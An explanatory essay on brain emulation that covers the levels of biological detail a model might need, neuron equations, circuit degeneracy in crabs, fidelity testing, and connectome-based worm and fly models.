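# How much biological detail a brain emulation must capture, and whether emulations would be safer than learned AI

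## What is a brain emulation, and at what levels of detail could one be built?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the processes that cause it. In the usual proposal, researchers would scan the structure of one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build software that behaves essentially like the original. Popular writing calls this "uploading". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, and the whole-brain models built so far are of very small animals, such as the fruit fly.

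Most technical discussion starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's (2008) roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and mentions several motives for the work. Scientists could use a faithful model to study how perception and memory arise, clinicians could try out treatments on it, and some people hope that AI with a human architecture would be easier to align with human values. All of this depends on how much of the brain's biology the model has to contain, which the report treats as an open, empirical question.

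### Neurons, synapses and glia

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion of them, a mouse brain about 70 million, and a fruit fly brain about 140,000, while the worm *C. elegans* has about 300 in its whole body. A neuron has a cell body, which contains the nucleus, and two kinds of extension (Kelly 2022, *Neurons and Glia*). Dendrites are branches that collect signals from other neurons. The axon is a cable that carries the neuron's own signal away, and in some neurons it is more than a metre long.

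That signal is the spike, or action potential, a swing of about 100 millivolts in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a millisecond. The spikes of any one neuron look much alike, so their shape carries no information. The receiving cells respond to whether and when a spike occurs.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another cell, most often at one of the receiving cell's dendrites. When a spike reaches the end of the axon, the axon terminal releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. A human neuron has on the order of 10,000 synapses. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and long-term memory depends on these changes.

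Glial cells are the brain's other large population of cells, alongside neurons. Astrocytes regulate the ions around neurons, supply nutrients and help control the formation of new connections. Microglia are immune cells, oligodendrocytes wrap axons in a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals, and ependymal cells make the fluid that cushions the brain. Kelly reports that the ratio of glia to neurons is closer to one to one in some regions of primate brains, although neuroscientists long believed that glia outnumber neurons by ten to one or more.

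### Emulation and simulation

A brain emulation is a model that, given the same inputs and starting conditions as a brain, produces the same outputs because it implements the same internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs, by whatever means.

Their example of a simulation is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible. The diary contains far too little information to determine the internal state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory from the trace that the event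 left, or report that there was none.

The diary example conflates a lack of data with a difference in mechanism. Adding letters, recordings and decades of email would improve the imitation, a point *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) makes about language models in general. The result would still be a simulation. In practice, simulations and emulations differ in situations that the training data do not cover, because there a simulation can only extrapolate from patterns in its data.

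Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. A rule f carries that state forward under an input I, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state and its own rules, F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if it does this and F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

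Taken strictly, this definition would exclude any brain with chaotic dynamics, because a tiny error in the starting state would grow until the model and the original diverged. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. But brains function despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. It requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise, so that the emulation does something the original might have done.

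The words "at a chosen level of detail" are an important part of the definition, because an emulation can work without copying everything. A program that emulates an old computer, for example, copies the processor's operations on stored bits but can ignore the currents in the circuits, because small variations in current don't affect the logic. Physicists use the term scale separation when large-scale events follow their own rules, unaffected by the fine detail underneath. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls exactly requires computing the small ones.

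Brain emulation assumes that the brain has such a cut-off somewhere between atoms and whole regions. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that this could be false, and that whole brain emulation would then be infeasible. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. If the cut-off exists, engineers need to know the state of every component at that level and the local rules by which components affect each other, but not why a patch of cortex is organised as it is or how intelligence arises from it.

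### The ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which the cut-off might lie, adapting a scheme John Fiala proposed at the workshop. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the level above it and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level representations of information, as in classic AI |
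| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one functional module, with its links to other areas |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each part of the cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of cell chemistry |
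| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

An emulation at the least detailed level needs little computing power, but someone has to know what each brain area computes. Near the most detailed level, the rules are basic mechanics, so the modeller needs almost no theory of the brain but an enormous amount of data and computation. Programs that simulate individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds of activity, and at best a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic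 at present to emulate even a single neuron this way for a useful length of time.

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants converged on levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models. Two others thought a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 and 9, although a mature one could run mostly on levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what they could leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, while others put that minimum at level 5. Fiala also thought that capturing the full contribution of ion channels, internal chemical messengers and unreliable synapses would probably take level 6 or deeper. Sandberg and Bostrom built their roadmap around levels 4 to 6 and left room for deeper ones.

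The workshop poll is weak evidence because the group was small (the roadmap names thirteen participants) and consisted of people interested enough in brain emulation to attend. The experts whom Zanichelli and colleagues consulted in 2025 still disagreed about what an emulation would require.

The ladder also has no rung for some disputed features, because it sorts detail by depth, from networks down to particles. For example, an emulation could include glial cells, or signalling molecules that diffuse through the fluid between cells, in either coarse or fine detail. Sandberg and Bostrom covered such features in a separate list of informal estimates. They thought an emulation would very likely need synapses that adapt, as well as undiscovered ion channels and undiscovered chemical signals. They rated signals that diffuse between cells "somewhat likely" to matter and glia "possible".

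Sandberg and Bostrom rated quantum computation "very unlikely". According to a calculation from 2000 that they cite, quantum states in a neuron's ions and internal scaffolding would decay about ten orders of magnitude faster than neural activity unfolds, too quickly to affect it. Supporters of quantum theories of mind reply that some mechanism might protect those states, but Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the brain uses quantum effects beyond ordinary chemistry.

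### Two ways to model a neuron

The difference between level 4 and level 5 is easiest to see in the equations. The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which the textbook chapter *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives from an electrical circuit. The cell's membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, and charge slowly leaks out through it, as through a resistor. The voltage then obeys

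τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane, and du/dt is the rate at which it changes. The resting voltage, u_rest, is the voltage the cell returns to when it receives no input. I(t) is the current flowing in at time t, which in a network comes mostly from synapses, and R is the membrane's resistance to leakage. The time constant τ (tau) equals R times the membrane's capacitance and determines how quickly the effect of an input on the voltage fades. For a typical neuron, it is about 10 milliseconds.

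The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second pushes it away. Whenever u reaches a threshold ϑ (theta), a separate rule records a spike and resets u to a lower value. With a steady input I₀, the voltage climbs towards u_rest + R·I₀. The neuron fires repeatedly if that value is above the threshold and never fires if it is below. A brief pulse of current raises the voltage at once, but the rise fades to a bit more than a third of its initial size after ten milliseconds and to less than one per cent after fifty. Two weak inputs may therefore trigger a spike only if they arrive close together.

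This is a point neuron, meaning that it has no spatial extent. An input at the tip of a dendrite can differ from one beside the cell body only in the strength the modeller assigns it. The model also has no branches on which two inputs could interact before reaching the cell body.

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a much richer description of the membrane in 1952, from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. In the form that Gerstner and Kistler (2002) give in *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, it reads

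C · du/dt = I(t) − g_Na·m³h·(u − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(u − E_K) − g_L·(u − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance. The last three terms are currents of sodium ions, potassium ions and a general leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of the channels for that current, and each E is the voltage towards which the current drives the cell, about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium, compared with a resting voltage of −65. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each changes according to its own equation, at a rate that depends on the voltage.

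These gates produce spikes without a separate rule. A rise in voltage increases m, which opens sodium channels. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The slower variable h then shuts the sodium channels while n opens the potassium ones, and the voltage falls back below its resting level. In Gerstner and Kistler's example, a one-millisecond pulse of 7.0 microamperes per square centimetre sets off a full spike of about 100 millivolts, while a pulse of 6.9 moves the voltage by less than 10 millivolts. The model cell can also fire with no excitatory input if an inhibitory current holds its voltage down and then suddenly stops, whereas a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron would only drift back to rest.

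A compartment model represents a neuron's spatial structure by dividing it into pieces small enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform within each. Each piece has its own membrane equation and mix of ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring pieces. A long unbranched stretch of dendrite might need one compartment every 100 to 200 micrometres, while a densely branched stretch might need one every 10 micrometres or less. This division lets the model capture local activity in dendrites. For example, a cluster of inputs can set off a spike in one branch that never reaches the cell body, or that has an effect there that the inputs would not have had separately. Modellers have used anything from two compartments per neuron to several thousand. A human brain would need about 10¹⁵ compartments if each synapse had its own.

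The extra detail requires much more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom quote an estimate that simulating a millisecond of activity takes about 5 arithmetic operations for an integrate-and-fire neuron and about 1,200 for a single Hodgkin-Huxley compartment. A model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003 has only two variables and needs about 13 operations, yet it reproduces as wide a range of firing patterns as the full Hodgkin-Huxley equations, without representing any ion channels. In the terms used above, it is a simulation of a neuron, and a modeller can put it inside an emulation of a network. This is legitimate if the model captures every effect that processes below the level of the spike have on the rest of the brain, which is the assumption of scale separation applied to one cell.

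### The least that counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues introduced the term "minimal brain emulation" to distinguish brain emulations from looser, brain-inspired models. The report's later website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), summarizes the requirements. The model must cover approximately all the neurons, and an accurate synapse-level connectome must constrain its wiring. It must also represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. This is roughly level 4 in Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme.

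The full text of the report counts a model as "whole-brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons, while the website requires at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. For a fruit fly, the two neuron thresholds differ by a few thousand cells. For a human, even the stricter threshold would let a model omit more than four billion neurons, about sixty times as many as a mouse has. Neither version specifies which neurons may be missing.

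An emulation can meet the minimum and still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity as a separate quantity, to be measured against recordings from the real brain. The short definition also doesn't require synapses to change, so a frozen emulation, whose connection strengths never change, could satisfy it.

Schons, who led the work on the report, sets much stricter requirements for a "biologically faithful" emulation in his own guide. He asks for neurons with many compartments, non-neural cell types, the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole populations of cells respond) and a virtual body. Most of the dispute over biological detail is about the items on his list that are missing from the minimal one.

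### Four targets

Part of that dispute arises because people have different kinds of emulation in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom defined levels of success ranging from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of a person's identity. Zanichelli and colleagues score models on the complexity of their behaviour, their personality and how long they can keep learning. For the question of biological detail, it helps to distinguish four targets.

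The most modest goal is to reproduce species-typical behaviour. For example, a model worm would crawl towards food, or a model mouse brain would fall into slow-wave sleep and wake again. Because every healthy member of the species does these things, researchers can average their measurements over many animals, and a model can succeed without capturing any individual's peculiarities.

A working generic human mind has to hold a conversation, reason, plan and learn new tasks, but it need not reproduce a particular person. Its builders can tolerate errors that alter its temperament or erase some of its past, as long as the result is still a competent human being. Averages across brains would not be enough, however, because an adult's command of language and knowledge of the world come from experience. The builders must either copy the traces of that experience from a real brain or have the model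 learn from its own experience, as a child does.

Reproducing a particular person's memories and character requires more accuracy than emulating a generic human mind. An error that turns one normal person into a different normal person would not matter for the generic mind, but it counts as a failure here. Sandberg and Bostrom's test is that the emulation should resemble the original brain more closely than it resembles any other, and should keep most of its memories and skills. The most important features to get right are therefore those that distinguish the person's brain from others, which a modeller of species-typical behaviour can ignore. Patients have recovered from near-drowning in cold water with their identities intact after their brain activity had temporarily stopped, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulated person would lose only the most recent memories if the scan did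 not preserve the brain's activity at that moment. Schons calls it "absolutely unclear" how much accuracy is needed to preserve identity.

The fourth target is a mind that keeps learning for years. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would be severely confused and unable to form new lasting memories, as in anterograde amnesia. An emulation meant to run for a few days would need synapses that change, but it could probably ignore new neurons, which take more than a week to have any effect. One meant to run for years would also have to reproduce slower processes. Some of the small spines on which synapses sit appear or vanish within hours or days, and dendrites grow and retract branches over months. A slightly wrong plasticity rule may do no visible harm in an afternoon, but its errors can accumulate for as long as the emulation runs.

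An emulation could meet either of these last two targets without meeting the other. A frozen emulation might recall its original's childhood in detail but forget every conversation as soon as it ended. A generic mind with good plasticity rules might learn for decades but would not reproduce any particular person.

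## How can we tell whether a biological detail has to be simulated?

An emulation doesn't necessarily have to include a part of the biology just because the brain fails without it, though this is a common argument for including it. A person faints within seconds if blood stops reaching the brain, yet most models of neurons leave out blood. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, for example, treat the sodium and potassium voltages, E_Na and E_K, as constants. In a living cell, these voltages depend on differences in ion concentration across the membrane, which molecular pumps maintain with energy that the blood supplies. Setting the voltages to +50 and −77 millivolts assumes that the pumps always have enough energy, so the model doesn't need to simulate the circulation.

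Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, suggest that copying a limited oxygen supply might even be undesirable. They also treat oxygen supply as a borderline case, because local regulation of blood flow could affect behaviour in ways that only specific tests would detect.

An animal's doing well after losing a component is also unreliable evidence that a model can omit it, because other parts of the animal may have compensated. When geneticists alter the expression of one ion channel, for instance, the neuron may change the density of others, as Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) point out. A model with fixed parameters would not make that adjustment, so it could fail without the channel even though the animal copes.

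### Four tests

Four questions are more useful than asking whether the brain needs something:

1. Does the detail hold state that varies with experience?
2. Does that state change the brain's outputs on the timescale of interest?
3. Can a simpler variable predict its effect?
4. Can researchers infer its value from something they already measure?

If a detail has no changing state, or its state has no effect within the period the emulation has to cover, the model can replace it with a constant. If a simpler variable predicts the detail's effect, the model can use that variable instead of the underlying chemistry. If researchers can infer the detail's value from something like the size of a synapse in a microscope image, the model must still include it, but the scan doesn't have to measure it separately. If none of these shortcuts works, the detail has to be both measured directly and simulated.

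A constant may still differ from one person to the next. Linssen and Koene mention COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked a common variant of the gene to better working memory. Experience doesn't change the gene, so an emulation could treat the enzyme's efficiency as fixed. But an emulation of a particular person would need the value for that person's variant.

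### A worked example: ion-channel density

Ion-channel density, the number of channels of a given type in a patch of membrane, determines the maximum conductances, which are the g values in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Much of the evidence about it comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. Because the rhythm is so regular, researchers can easily tell whether the circuit, or a model of it, is working.

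Channel density meets the criterion of varying with experience. Prinz and colleagues cite experiments in crayfish, fruit flies and mice in which a neuron's electrical activity altered its conductances.

The density of ion channels usually changes over hours or longer, so an emulation that runs for a minute could hold it fixed, but the fixed value still has to be roughly right. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms and very different conductances. They changed the conductances at random, by up to 100%, and checked how often the rhythm survived. In every model, changing the channel conductances disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synaptic conductances by the same percentage.

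The comparison is a little uneven, since each trial altered 27 channel conductances but only seven synapses. But Fournier and colleagues also varied just two conductances at a time in two of the models, and the rhythm survived across 49–61% of the tested range for pairs of channel conductances and 62–94% for pairs of synapses. It is less clear whether this result carries over to the cortex, because all the synapses in the pyloric circuit are inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that synapses might matter more in a circuit dominated by excitation.

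Under steady conditions, a modeller can often adjust a much simpler model neuron until it fires like the original, and artificial networks trained to imitate a single neuron extend this approach. The match may fail when conditions change. Two cells can fire alike while relying on different mixtures of ion channels, and a neuromodulator that closes one type of channel will then affect them differently.

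Channel density is the hardest detail to infer from existing measurements. Electron microscopy, the usual method for mapping a connectome, reveals very little about how ion channels are distributed, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Knowing a cell's type narrows the range of possible densities but doesn't determine the exact value. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crabs and found that each varied three- to fourfold. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses, can preserve molecular labels and might eventually make it possible to measure channel densities.

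An emulation therefore needs channel density in some form, but the standard scan doesn't provide it. How much this matters depends on how exact the density values have to be.

### Similar rhythms from different circuits

The strongest evidence that exact values may not matter comes from Prinz and colleagues, who simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell model of the pyloric circuit. They tested every combination of five or six versions of each cell, which differed in channel densities, and five or six strengths for each of the seven synapses, from zero to a level that overwhelms the receiving cell. The simulations took several months on a computer cluster.

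About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and kept only the circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobster average on every feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. They included every possible combination of the model cells, and six of the seven synapses took values across the whole range. The seventh, between the two follower cells, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals.

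Biologists call it degeneracy when different underlying parameters produce much the same behaviour. This suggests that a scan could get many individual values wrong without ruining the emulation. But 97.8% of the combinations failed the strict standard. The circuit can work with a very wide range of values for almost any one parameter, as long as the values of the others are compatible with it.

A search over models shows which circuits could work, but real animals might use only a few of them. *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) questions whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. Direct measurements address part of this objection. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that conductances and channel gene expression in identified neurons vary two- to sixfold between animals.

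### Averages that fail, and circuits that diverge

Averaging sets of values that each work can produce a set that doesn't, even for one cell. Golowasch and colleagues gave 2,000 copies of a model neuron random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired in bursts of a single spike. A neuron built from the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst. The researchers also tried 500 more sets of values within about one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% produced single spikes.

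A neuron can fire a second spike only if it has enough sodium conductance to start that spike and enough potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. The single-spike neurons therefore had low sodium conductance, low potassium conductance, or both. On a graph of one conductance against the other, they form an L, with one arm along each axis. The average of points from both arms lies between the arms, where both conductances are high enough for extra spikes.

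Averaging did work for the neurons that fired several spikes per burst. But researchers who measured sodium channels in one group of cells and potassium channels in another would learn only that both tend to be low, and would miss the relationship between them. This is a problem even for a model of species-typical behaviour, which researchers might hope to build from averages over many animals. Golowasch and colleagues recommend measuring the components in the same preparation.

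Degenerate circuits also stop being interchangeable under stress. Marder finds that the pyloric rhythm looks normal in all the crabs at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature. As the temperature rises, the rhythm speeds up, becomes irregular and eventually collapses, in a different way in each animal. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) reports the same pattern in the circuit's isolated pacemaker cells, with very similar frequencies at moderate temperatures and widely different ones at high temperatures.

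Some of these hidden differences come from experience. At 11°C, crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was unusually warm, were indistinguishable from crabs caught in 2006 and 2016. But at 31°C, the crabs from the warm years still had robust rhythms, while the rhythms of the others had stopped.

The range of acceptable parameters shrinks as a circuit has to work under more conditions. In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) looked for models that keep their rhythm as the temperature changes. These models exist, but each requires suitable values for 31 conductances and 24 temperature sensitivities. Random search has virtually no chance of finding them, so they had to use an optimization method.

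An emulation could run at a constant simulated temperature, but it would still have to deal with neuromodulators, which alter conductances during ordinary waking, sleep and attention. Prinz and colleagues tested their circuits in only one state, and they acknowledge that requiring the models to work under various neuromodulators could narrow the set further.

### Is there a level at which detail drops out?

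Degeneracy supports a broader argument based on scale separation. Molecules in the brain move at random and cells constantly replace their proteins, yet people keep their skills and habits. The brain's behaviour therefore can't depend on its exact microscopic state. If neurons affect each other mainly through spikes and synapses, the processes inside a neuron should matter only through their effect on its spikes and synapses. A few summary variables per cell might then capture that effect.

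Stated precisely, let s be the full microscopic state of a brain and h(s) the coarser description that an emulation keeps, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. With f as the rule that updates this state under an input I, scale separation requires that, for every input the brain will encounter,

if h(s₁) = h(s₂), then h(f(I, s₁)) = h(f(I, s₂)).

Two brains that match at the coarse level must continue to match when they receive the same input, even if their finer details differ. If the brains are noisy, they only need to match to within the noise.

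The crabs violate this condition if h describes only the rhythm, because two animals with the same rhythm at 11°C diverge when the water warms. A modeller can add channel densities to h, but these depend on gene expression and protein turnover, which may differ between animals in ways that show up only later. Each addition brings h closer to s. The argument from noise shows that h doesn't have to be an exact copy of s, but h may still need many additions.

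Engineers design computers with a clear level below which physical details can be ignored. Brains evolved without such a design, and natural selection can preserve useful side effects at any scale. Linssen and Koene argue that a real system has no single inherent level of description, and that the links between the brain's dynamics at different scales might be impossible to work out. They also warn that small effects can add up. Genetic studies with more than 200,000 participants have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence test scores, each with a tiny influence. An emulation that omitted hundreds of seemingly negligible details could likewise differ greatly from the original brain.

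Even so, Linssen and Koene consider the level of cells a plausible cut-off, because researchers can already predict and control the spiking of single neurons quite well. The crab experiments are compatible with this. They suggest that a cut-off may exist for a given range of conditions and length of time, but may have to include finer detail as either increases.

### Fitting a model to recordings

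Some researchers hope to avoid the question by training a model on recordings instead of simulating the brain's mechanisms. Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes neural networks that learn to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from past recordings of both. The brain recordings could come from single neurons or larger regions, and Mitelut expects finer recordings to give better models. These "emulators" would be simulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, since their internal processes need not match the brain's. Mitelut replies that a sufficiently accurate model must implicitly capture the brain's causal structure.

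The theory rests on a conjecture that behaviour and conscious states depend only on the sequence of neural activity, and not on what causes it. As evidence, Mitelut cites operations on awake patients in which electrical stimulation produced emotions, images or a desire to move. An outside cause can therefore start the relevant activity, but the patient's own neurons still carried out everything that followed the pulse, so these experiments don't show that the circuit is unnecessary.

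Mitelut estimates that recording 15 rodents continuously for two years, at 128 sites each and 1,000 samples per second per site, would yield on the order of 100 trillion data points. He estimates that the language model GPT-4 was trained on a comparable amount of data. But samples a millisecond apart are often nearly identical, so the recordings would contain much less information than the total suggests. In a mouse, each site would also have to represent more than half a million neurons.

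A much larger, privately funded project along these lines began in November 2026. Stanford University plans to train a model of the human brain on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Participants will watch and describe audiovisual scenes, among other tasks, while researchers record their brains with two methods in turn. A powerful form of functional MRI tracks blood oxygen and flow at a resolution of about a millimetre, and magnetoencephalography detects the magnetic fields of neural activity with millisecond timing.

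A cubic millimetre of human cortex can contain about 16,000 neurons, so neither method comes close to recording single cells. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's project page, *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), presents the "super-resolution" hypothesis that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, as well as detailed behaviour, will reveal activity at a finer scale than either method measures. The team plans to test the model on conditions that were not in its training data.

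The main objection is that passive recordings often can't fix a model's parameters uniquely, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn. In the search by Prinz and colleagues, a recording that met the strict lobster standard would have left up to 452,516 candidate circuits, and tighter matching still left hundreds with very different synapses. More hours of recording under the same conditions wouldn't distinguish circuits that behave alike under them. Stimulating or silencing particular neurons could, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine large recordings with such interventions. Researchers using non-invasive imaging on healthy volunteers can vary what the volunteers see and do, but can't switch off chosen cells.

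How much this matters depends on the goal. Stanford wants to predict how brains respond to stimuli, tasks and eventually treatments, and two models that make the same correct predictions are equally useful for that. Copying a particular person is much harder, because the planned data cover only about 140 hours per participant and most of a person's memories would never come up in that time. The model would have to make up the rest, as would the language model trained on a diary.

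### Functional tests of fidelity

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a mind-uploading organisation, propose to determine how much detail is needed by testing finished emulations. A builder would make several versions with different amounts of detail, compare each with the original person and look for the closest match within the budget. The same method applies to numerical choices such as the simulation timestep. Too long a timestep makes neurons fire in artificial synchrony, but halving it typically doubles the computation.

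Their tests cover both network activity and behaviour. The network tests compare firing rates, the spacing and synchrony of spikes, and responses to stimuli. The behavioural tests include standard psychological tasks, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They also check whether the emulation can recall the person's memories and use the person's professional skills. The emulation should match the original person's performance even where it was poor, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

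A test is of little use unless wrong models fail it, so it needs controls, such as putting a worm's brain in a fly's body to see whether the fly's behaviour depends on the fly's wiring. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a standard set of tests or on passing scores, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. The set should probably include unusual conditions, such as simulated drugs or sleep loss, because ordinary conditions can hide large differences, as in the crabs. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the upload, before the new life changes the person's personality and goals, but tests at that point would miss a faulty plasticity rule whose errors take months to accumulate.

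Functional tests also come late, after the brain has been scanned. Builders can find out that a detail is unnecessary by removing it and seeing whether the scores change, but only if the scan captured it. They can't go back for a detail they missed, because scanning destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend a "detail-first" strategy in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. Researchers would collect recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same animals, and use them to learn which details a faithful model needs before anyone pays to scan a mammal's brain. They would still have to repeat some of these comparisons in mammals, since a detail that doesn't matter in a fly may matter in a human.

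## How far does the wiring diagram alone get?

Researchers have had a connectome of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of it. Computing power is not the obstacle, because an ordinary computer can simulate the worm's roughly 300 neurons.

### Forty years with the worm's map

The 1986 map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly from one cell to another. White and colleagues spent 15 years on it, tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images, as Zanichelli and colleagues recount. They combined images from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map doesn't describe any single worm. Later maps of single worms show that 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age.

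A bigger problem is that the map doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly instead, so a modeller can't use a standard neuron with a threshold. To measure a cell's electrical properties directly, researchers have to cut the worm open and hold it still, and they have done this for only a small part of the nervous system. Since 2005 they have been able to control chosen neurons in the worm with light, a method called optogenetics, but large recordings still cover only about half of the neurons at once. Signals between neurons also often differ from what the wiring predicts, partly because some chemical messengers travel outside synapses.

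OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, had to borrow many of the missing values from other species. Its simulated neurons drive a simulated body, but the body doesn't yet send information back to them.

The most advanced worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues review is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It represents 136 neurons as compartment models with 14 types of ion channel, inside a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body moves through a simulated fluid, and its sensory input feeds back to the neurons. The model worm crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Deleting its synapses and gap junctions stops it from moving forward properly.

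BAAIWorm includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, far below the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a whole-brain model. Like every other worm model, it leaves out neuropeptides, and it doesn't attempt behaviours such as sleeping or learning to avoid a harmful smell. Zhao and colleagues checked only five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned values to the rest by functional group. They tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model can predict worm activity.

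Recordings of neural activity, without a model of the mechanism behind it, don't yet allow long predictions either. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the activity of 284 worms, and the best networks could predict about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

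Given this history, a very crude model of the fruit fly worked surprisingly well. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated 127,400 neurons from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fly's brain. Every simulated neuron is an identical leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds after a spike. These values come from earlier studies of flies.

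The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w(j→i) = (number of synapses from j to i) × s(j) × W_syn

Here s(j) is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. A separate program uses the appearance of each neuron's synapses to predict which neurotransmitter it releases. The model treats neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. It counts the 7% that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, although these chemicals often act as neuromodulators.

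Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W_syn, which is the effect of a single synapse. They set it to 0.275 millivolts so that when sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A synapse's effect fades within milliseconds, so with these values about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire.

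The model has no body, and its connections never change, so it is frozen in the sense used earlier. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. In a typical experiment, the researchers made a set of taste neurons fire at a chosen average rate and recorded which other neurons fired during one simulated second. They repeated this 30 times. Each simulated second took about five minutes on one processor thread.

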